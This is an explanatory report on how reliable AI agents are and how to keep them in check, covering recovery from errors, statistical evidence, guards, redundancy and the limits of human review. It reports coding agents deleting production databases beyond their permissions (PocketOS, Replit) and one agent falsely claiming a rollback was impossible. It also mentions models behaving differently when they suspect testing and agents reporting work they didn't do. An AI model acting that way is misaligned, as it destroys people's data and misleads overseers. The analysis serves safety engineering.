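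*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations in 12 business tasks, including wire transfers and subscription renewals. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81 percent of the tasks under normal conditions. When confirmations went missing and the software simply retried, Gemini recovered in only 21 percent of the trials it could otherwise complete, and duplicate actions occurred in 66 percent of all trials. The retry rule was part of the test software, so these results reflect a failure of that common design more than of the model's judgement.

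Adding keys to the agent's requests raised the recovery rate only to 33 percent, because most receiving systems ignored the keys. When the researchers made every receiving system recognise them, the rate for Gemini and a second model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, rose to 97 percent, with no duplicates. The surrounding software also has to supply the keys. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, a model that had to supply its own gave repeated requests new keys, so the keys could not identify the repeats.

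Recovery also depended on when the connection failed. Retrying worked in 78 percent of trials when the connection failed before anything had happened, but never when it failed partway through a change with several parts. Checking the state before retrying raised recovery in those partial cases to only 26 percent. A company can avoid many of these cases by dividing a task so that each step either happens completely or doesn't happen at all.

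### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company lost its production database, the one its customers were using, on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, it ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it also allowed deletions. The volume contained the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and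 seemed to have erased the backups too.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. PocketOS then restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the data from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

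Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in an April 27 post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer was running again "with all their data". Crane had believed that the backups were in the deleted volume and lost with it. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from.

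PocketOS therefore seems to have lost no data permanently, but recovery took about three days, and for most of that time the company had to work with data three months out of date. Its customers had to do much of the emergency work, although they hadn't chosen to use the agent.

A delay before deletion would have made the error easy to reverse. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person deleted on its website, but erased it immediately when a program sent the same request through its programming interface. Crane noticed the deletion in minutes, so with the same 48-hour wait, PocketOS could have cancelled it that afternoon and kept everything. Railway has since added the delay to the programming interface.

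A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented this deletion, but it wouldn't have helped recover data deleted with a legitimate token. Separate backups that PocketOS could restore itself would have saved everything up to the latest copy. Written instructions had already failed, since by Crane's account the project's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands. Abdelwahab says Railway's general approach is to make destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

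The loss at Replit in July 2025 was similar, but there the agent was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he had told it to change nothing. It then said that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Had he believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently. People therefore need a way to check what they can restore without relying on the agent that caused the damage.

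### The value of keeping a choice open

Reversibility is valuable even when nobody has made a mistake, because new information may change which choice is best. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* showed this independently in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Developers who wait can still build later, but nobody can restore the area once they have built on it. Comparing the average benefits of building and preserving leaves out the value of being able to decide later, with better information.

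An agent deciding whether to delete old records faces the same problem. Suppose storing them costs a company $50,000 a year, and there is a 6 percent chance that a court will demand them in the second year. If the court demands them and the company no longer has them, it will lose $1 million. The company will know at the start of the second year whether the court wants them.

| Choice | First year | Second year | Expected total |
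|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | Saves 50,000 dollars | Saves 50,000, with a 6% chance of losing 1 million | 40,000 dollars |
| Keep for a year, then decide | Saves nothing | Saves 50,000 if the court doesn't want them (94%) | 47,000 dollars |
| Move to a cheap archive for a year, then decide | Saves 45,000 | Saves 50,000 if the court doesn't want them (94%) | 92,000 dollars |

If the company compared only deleting the records now with keeping them for both years, it would delete them, because deleting is worth 40,000 dollars and keeping them is worth nothing. Waiting is better, at 47,000 dollars. The archive is the best choice by far, because it saves most of the storage cost and keeps the decision reversible. The company should be willing to pay up to 45,000 dollars to set one up, which is how much more the archive is worth than waiting.

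This value depends on learning something useful while the choice is still open. If the court did not decide for five years, waiting one year would cost the company 50,000 dollars without giving it any new information.

### Whether easy undo makes people careless

People who know they can reverse a mistake may take less care to avoid it, and may let an agent work by trial and error. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80 percent of the AIOpsLab problems and took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 seconds when it could try only once.

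When a company really can undo an action, its staff would have to become much more careless to cancel the benefit. Suppose an agent gets 1 percent of 2-million-dollar payments wrong and the company recovers nothing, for an average loss of 20,000 dollars per payment. If the company then finds a way to recover 90 percent of each loss, but its staff grow careless and the error rate triples, the average loss still falls to 6,000 dollars. The error rate would have to rise tenfold to cancel the gain, or in general by a factor of 1/(1 − r), where r is the fraction of each loss recovered.

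Carelessness is more dangerous when it spreads to actions that nobody can undo. Staff who have reversed dozens of an agent's database changes may start to check its emails less closely too. Sent emails can't be undone, so if three times as many disclose private information, the harm triples. A clear warning before irreversible actions could help, but only if it is rare enough for people to read it. Waghmare and Sufi's approval rules would have interrupted people 1,904 times across 1,209 recorded tasks that contained no attack.

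Delays also slow work down. Waiting two days before deleting a database usually just uses some extra storage, but making an agent wait two days to cancel a stolen password would do harm, because the thief could keep using it.

The company can calculate whether delaying a payment is worthwhile. Suppose that holding each 2-million-dollar payment for a day raises the chance of catching an error in time from 50 to 90 percent, and that the company loses the full payment if it misses an error and nothing if it catches it. If the agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, the delay saves an average of 800 dollars per payment. If the delay also makes the company miss a 1 percent discount on one payment in a hundred, it costs an average of 200 dollars per payment, so the company should wait. If the agent got only one payment in 10,000 wrong, the delay would save an average of 80 dollars, less than it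 costs, and the company should pay at once.

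## Showing that failures are rare enough

Whether the company should hold its payments for a day depends on whether its agent gets one in 1,000 payments wrong or one in 10,000. At 100 large payments a year, the company could need decades of its own records to tell which.

Engineers who build railway signals, chemical plants and aircraft faced this problem long before anybody used AI agents. They first decide how rare a failure must be, based on the harm it would do, then look for evidence that it is that rare.

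### From the harm to a target

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a fuel valve when a boiler overheats. Rausand explains in *System Reliability Theory* that engineers can use a risk assessment to determine how likely such a system must be to work. One tool for this is the risk graph, a kind of decision tree. An engineer estimates how severe the harm would be, how often people are in the danger zone, whether they could escape, and how often the dangerous situation would arise. The graph then gives a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. The levels have two scales, one for systems that act only rarely and one for systems in frequent or constant use.

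| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure each time the system has to act | Dangerous failures per hour of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a boiler overheats once a year, and its owner will accept an explosion once in 2,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail once in every 2,000 overheatings, which is safety integrity level 3. If the boiler stood beside a school and the owner accepted an explosion only once in 50,000 years, the system would need level 4. For the worst risks, the graph in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives no level, because a single electronic system is not enough.

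These figures apply to random hardware faults, such as a relay that wears out. According to the software company itemis, nobody can put a meaningful probability on software faults, so the standard also requires stricter design and checking methods at each higher level. An AI agent therefore wouldn't qualify for level 4 just because it failed fewer than one test in 10,000.

Aviation has a similarly strict target. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent a safe landing, be expected in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of a type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that lifetime at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. The target is therefore about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

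### The rule of three

Suppose an agent handles n test payments without an error. If its true error rate is p and the payments are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, a statistician can set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

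p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 300 payments without an error, the company can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that the agent gets fewer than one payment in 100,000 wrong, the company needs about 300,000 trials without an error.

| Decision | Tolerable error rate | Faultless trials needed | Time to collect them from real work |
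|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1 in 6 | 17 | Less than a day |
| Large payment, 99% recoverable | 1 in 101 | 300 | 3 years |
| Large payment, not recoverable | 1 in 10,001 | 30,000 | 300 years |
| Large payment, with a stricter limit | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 years |

Better recovery therefore reduces both the reliability the system needs and the evidence the company needs to demonstrate it. If the company can get back 99 percent of a wrong payment, it needs only a hundredth as many trials as it would if it could get nothing back.

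Good agents can fail such a test through bad luck. An agent that errs on average once in 300,000 payments has a third of the error rate that the strictest limit in the table allows, but it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 300,000 trials without an error. If it makes one error, the company needs about 474,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

Rabanser and colleagues gave each model 130 attempts at airline tasks. By the same rule, a perfect score would show only that the model's error rate was below 2.3 percent.

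### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

A company can avoid the 3,000-year wait if it can test the agent on simulated invoices. If each invoice takes a minute, 100 copies of the agent can process 300,000 in about two days. Aircraft software is much harder to test because it runs continuously and its target is very strict.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers who ran ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, and one failure would still be too few to estimate the rate well.

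Even if programmers fix every fault they find, testing a program until it is reliable enough can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing, because it would so rarely cause a failure.

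They also found that a system that acts rarely could meet even this target if engineers can test it quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, software that acts once a month would need only 16 days of testing. An agent that makes large payments is closer to this case than to an aircraft's flight controls, so running enough tests is less of an obstacle than making them resemble real work.

Littlewood and Strigini, two researchers on software reliability, also argued in 1993 that testing can't establish ultra-high reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby use a result that appears to come from their work. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50 percent. More generally, if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of another x hours without failure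 is

n / (n + x)

After 300 faultless payments, the same formula gives a 75 percent chance that the next 100 will also be faultless. Littlewood concludes in a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels of reliability one can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest".

Aircraft nevertheless have an excellent safety record, because regulators don't rely on tests alone. Engineers also examine how the software works and why it should be free of serious faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if this work makes them 95 percent confident that there are no faults, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more failure-free hours. Engineers can then put a few aircraft into service and use each year's experience to justify more flying the next year. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this exposes the first users to more risk.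 Bloomfield and Rushby accept that, but think it is justified if the risk is tolerable from the start.

Tests alone cannot justify the tenfold gain for a neural network. The gain depends on understanding the design, and nobody understands the inner workings of a large model well enough to say that it contains no serious faults.

### What can make the evidence worthless

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the agent will meet, that the answer key is right, and that the future will be like the past. These assumptions can fail in several ways for AI agents.

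An agent's error rate can rise when conditions change, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, and the agent pays half of those but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is one in 20,000. If fraudsters discover the weakness and send ten times as many false invoices, the error rate rises to about one in 2,000. Companies have to allow for criminals deliberately looking for such weaknesses, a problem engineers don't face when they assess how aircraft software handles the weather.

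The agent can change too. If its developer replaces the model in September, the 300,000 faultless payments from June are evidence about a model that the company no longer uses. They may still be relevant if the two models are similar, but nobody knows how much they should count. A new instruction or connection to the company's accounts raises the same problem. The company can easily rerun its simulated tests after each update, but it can't repeat years of real payments.

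A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2.

### Trusting the AI component as little as possible

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers write an assurance case, which sets out their reasons for believing that a system is safe. It starts from one main claim, such as "the company will never send more than 20,000 dollars to an account it has not verified". The engineers divide this into smaller claims that a reviewer can challenge separately, and support each with evidence. The smaller claims might include that every payment passes through a particular program, that the program compares the amount with the limit correctly, and that the agent cannot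 change the list of verified accounts.

An assurance case is much weaker if it has to include the claim "the AI agent recognises forged invoices", because only test results support that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend designing the system so that its safety depends on the AI as little as possible. They contrast this with making the AI itself trustworthy through training and testing, but regard the two as ends of a spectrum and expect many real systems to need some of each.

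The main tool is a guard, a simple, separately verified mechanism that blocks or overrides an AI system's actions when they go outside set limits. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a block of airspace. An AI flies it, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional guidance system takes control if the aircraft strays.

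This resembles the simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the machine in normal use. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it can bring the machine to a safe state. The system has to switch to the simple controller while a safe outcome is still possible. If a drone flies towards its boundary at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs

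20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. If the switch takes half a second, the drone covers another 10 metres, so the simple controller has to take over at least 50 metres from the boundary. At twice the speed, it would have to take over at 180 metres. Engineers need to verify the position sensor, the switch and the brakes, but they don't need to know why the AI was flying towards the boundary.

A guard reduces how much evidence is needed about the AI. Suppose the AI would fly the drone out of its airspace on one flight in 100, and the guard fails to stop it one time in 100,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the drone escapes once in 10 million flights. About 300 flights are enough to check the one-in-100 figure. The guard still has to be very reliable, but it is simple enough for engineers to analyse completely. For a company, a guard that caps payments to unverified accounts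 at 20,000 dollars reduces the possible loss from a fraudulent invoice by 99 percent, which lowers the required reliability as much as recovering 99 percent of the money would.

But a guard needs information that doesn't come from the AI. If it takes the supplier's bank details from the invoice, it will approve a forged invoice as readily as the agent would. It has to compare those details with ones that somebody confirmed earlier through another channel. Cars are harder to guard because it takes AI to recognise most of what is on a road. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same predictions would have had no basis for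 braking.

A guard also needs a safe alternative. A train can stop and a payment can usually wait, but refusing to disconnect an overloaded power line may be as dangerous as disconnecting the wrong one. A guard can also only enforce rules that somebody can state precisely. It can stop an agent from spending more than 50 million dollars on an acquisition, but it can't determine whether the acquisition is a good idea.

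Simple guards can also be clumsy. One that brakes hard for every unknown object will stop a car for an empty cardboard box. Nuclear plants address this with three layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if that fails. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's safety target. The limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. A company could similarly have a second AI system refer odd invoices to a clerk, while a fixed rule blocks large payments to unverified accounts. The second system doesn't have to catch every bad invoice, because the rule still limits the loss.

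### Copies of a model can fail together

Engineers also make systems more reliable through redundancy, which means having several components do the same job. If three computers vote and each fails independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a million, that is about three in a trillion. Separate power supplies and housings make it fair to assume that failures from worn-out hardware are independent, but they don't justify the same assumption for failures from programming mistakes.

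John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently of one another. They used 27 versions of a program that different programmers had written to the same specification. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions ran on a million inputs, and each version failed on 0.07 percent of them on average. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance, probably because some inputs were harder and different people made mistakes on them.

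Copies of one AI model have much more in common than programs by different people. A simple way to calculate the effect is to treat a share β of each copy's errors as common to all the copies and the rest as independent. If each copy gets 1 percent of payments wrong, a majority vote gives these results.

| Share of errors in common (β) | Wrong payments with three copies | Limit with any number of copies |
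|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3,400 | No limit |
| 1% | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Adding copies removes only the independent errors. If a tenth of the errors are common, a thousand copies are hardly better than three.

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes, which limits how much it helps to use them together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across developers. A company that buys the two best models to check each other may therefore get two with similar weaknesses.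 The study used exam-style questions and a test of screening job applicants, so the rate of matching wrong answers could be higher or lower for payments.

Ordinary testing can easily miss errors that different versions of a program share. Butler and Finelli describe three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, while two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate of three in 100 million per hour, which is over 300 times too low.

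Redundancy is still useful. A second model that catches half of the first one's errors halves the company's losses, and the company can measure that reduction. But the company can't multiply the two models' small error rates and rely on the result. A guard that checks something different, such as whether the supplier confirmed its bank details by telephone, is less likely to fail on the same invoice as the agent.

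### Waymo's evidence from the road

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has gathered an unusual amount of evidence from real use. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver and, by Waymo's calculation, had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the reduction as 82 percent. Together the figures imply about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. With that many crashes, chance could change the 82 percent by only about three points in either direction. It is less certain that the comparison with human drivers is fair, and Loupia warns that the result depends on the method.

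An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. Over about 50 million miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception to this average.

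Even 271 million miles are too few for us to learn much about deaths. In the United States, a little over 10 people die per billion miles of driving, so human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars had caused none, the rule of three would show only that their rate was below about 11 per billion miles, which is roughly the human rate. To show that its cars are ten times safer, Waymo would need 3 billion miles without a death. A tenfold improvement may still not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said it would be a disaster if driverless cars killed even 320 people a year in Germany, a tenth of the number who die on its roads now. To show that its cars are a hundred times safer, Waymo would need 30 billion miles without a death.

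In November 2026 Waymo's cars failed in a way that these averages had not predicted. Three drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that similar incidents had led to a restriction and corrective steps in May, which did not solve the problem.

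Waymo says that none of the November incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they wouldn't appear in its injury statistics. Construction closures are also a very small part of all driving. If Waymo's cars met one closure every million miles and drove into one in ten, they would have driven into only about 27 in 271 million miles. Even if several of those cases had injured somebody, the overall injury rate would hardly have changed, but a 10 percent failure rate would be intolerable to the people working in the closures.

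The cars' errors are not independent either. A human driver who misreads a closure doesn't make the next driver more likely to misread it, but Waymo's cars share their software, and three of them entered the same closure. A large fleet produces evidence quickly, but it also lets one fault appear in many places at once. Similarly, a vendor whose agent made 100 large payments a year for each of 3,000 companies could observe 300,000 payments in a year, but a forged invoice that fooled the agent at one company would probably fool it at the others.

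Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counting minor breaches, such as a car passing within a metre of a pedestrian, as well as accidents. Minor breaches are much more common than collisions, so they can reveal a weakness before it injures anyone. California's regulator acted on incidents of this kind with an order that covered only freeways, and Waymo continued to carry passengers on city streets.

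## Whether human approval catches errors

A company that doesn't trust its agent with large payments can have a manager approve each one. If the agent gets 1 percent of payments wrong and the manager catches 80 percent of those errors, the share that still goes wrong is

0.01 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.002

or 0.2 percent. For payments of 2 million dollars that the company can't recover, the catch rate makes this difference.

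| Catch rate | Payments that still go wrong | Average loss per payment (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 in 100 | 20,000 |
| 14% | 1 in 116 | 17,200 |
| 40% | 1 in 167 | 12,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 500 | 4,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |

The agent saves about 200 dollars per payment, so only the case in the last row breaks even, not counting the cost of the manager's time.

The same manager catches a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, when the agent's work looks convincing, and when there are many requests to review. Suppose the company buys a better agent that gets 0.1 percent of payments wrong instead of 1 percent, and the manager, who now sees errors less often, catches 20 percent of them instead of 80. The share of wrong payments that go through falls from 0.2 to 0.08 percent, which is only a two-and-a-half-fold improvement even though the agent makes a tenth as many errors.

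### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes one of the clearest experiments since then, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

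| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done alone, so part of each drop may come from losing a helpful hint. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, in which 223 health professionals made worse diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that explanations of the AI's reasoning sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice.

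A reviewer who has seen the agent's answer is therefore not an independent check on it. A clerk who would miss one forged invoice in ten when working alone may miss many more when each comes with a note saying the agent has verified it, because the agent's mistake makes the clerk's more likely.

### Rare errors and frequent requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time overall, about 17 percent of the time when it came early in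 a session, and about 5 percent of the time when it came after 50 or more requests.

An automated check by another AI model blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Adding the testers would have helped very little, because they caught 6 of the 116 commands the check missed. If the two kinds of review had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make this automated check the default in its product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Even so, a catch rate of 14 percent is so far below 80 percent that a company shouldn't assume its own reviewers do well until it has tested them.

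People did better in a study where unwanted actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, and 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of these unwanted actions. The two studies also differ in their participants and in what counted as an error, so the rarity of errors may explain only part of the gap.

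Another group in Yan's study set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, putting off most of the decisions they could have made in advance. When the agent then asked about an unwanted action, they approved it 66.8 percent of the time. Overall, they blocked only about 40 percent of unwanted actions.

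In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93 percent in Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described what is known as approval fatigue, clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure.

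Many users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

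Human review remains the main safeguard for many agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

### Convincing work with hidden mistakes

Reviewers also miss errors when they have time to look at the finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the visible tests didn't detect. The instructions had warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

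Skill in the underlying work helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden mistakes and beginners 17 percent, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

An obvious failure in one task seemed to make participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

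A better display of an agent's work may not make people much better at catching its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants used the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. One person ordering food believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the shopping cart when there were only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. They often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's approach was reasonable.

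The most serious failures may also be the hardest to notice. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They sorted these into 23 types, such as ignoring an instruction, reporting work it hadn't done, or continuing to run without making progress. 73 experienced users read short scenarios and rated how serious and how noticeable each type was. The more serious types were generally less noticeable, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Participants rated bypassing a security control as the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5.

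These ratings are opinions, and people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. The study also shows that asking reviewers what goes wrong reveals little. Only 36 of the 73 people could describe a specific failure before they read the scenarios, but afterwards each type of failure was familiar to at least one of them from experience. Mittal and colleagues recommend that software preview an agent's whole plan for consequential tasks, group its actions by goal as it works, and back up its final report with evidence such as screenshots.

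### How supervision wears down the supervisor

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge points out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, then relies on those operators in the emergencies it can't handle. An operator who switches power lines every day knows how the grid responds. After two years of watching software do the switching, the same operator may have to take over in an emergency with little recent practice.

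*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that when people supervise AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goal while judging a long, fast stream of plans, commands and explanations, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing or code that passes its tests. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake.

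The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve their actions. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reinforce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder. The paper predicts this loop but doesn't measure it. Much of its evidence for lost skills comes from chatbots, older kinds of automation and users' own reports.

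Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six kinds. For a company that reviews payments, they could look like this.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | The manager records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Better choice of what to review | Software checks the sums, and the manager sees related payments together |
| Monitoring of the reviewers | The company plants known errors and watches for reviews that become suspiciously quick |
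| Training | Staff regularly process invoices without the agent |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Roles and incentives | The reviewer has no quota to meet and gains nothing when a payment goes through |

Breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when a reviewer's judgement has already slipped. The drawbacks include workplace surveillance and user resistance, since people may dislike software that makes them think harder. The paper proposes using these remedies together but doesn't test the combination.

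One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent acts, so its user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary, partly because that training depends on people's approval.

Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers harmless but wrong proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect, and recording how long reviewers take to approve and how often they refuse. If approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy allows. A manager who catches 40 of 50 planted errors probably has a true catch rate between 67 and 89 percent. But 50 planted errors among 100 real payments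 would make errors common, and the manager might catch a much smaller share once the planting stopped. The company would do better to spread the test over several years or keep planting errors permanently.

### Errors that come in clusters

A reviewer with limited time could concentrate on the moments when errors are most likely, which may be soon after another error. For example, an agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then be misled by the confusing result. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, looked for this pattern in two sets of recorded runs. One came from coding sessions in five software projects, and the researchers set aside 78 of these sessions, containing 52 errors, for testing. The other had 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. In both sets, a model that used earlier errors as well as context, such as the project and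 the age of the session, predicted later errors better than a model that used context alone.

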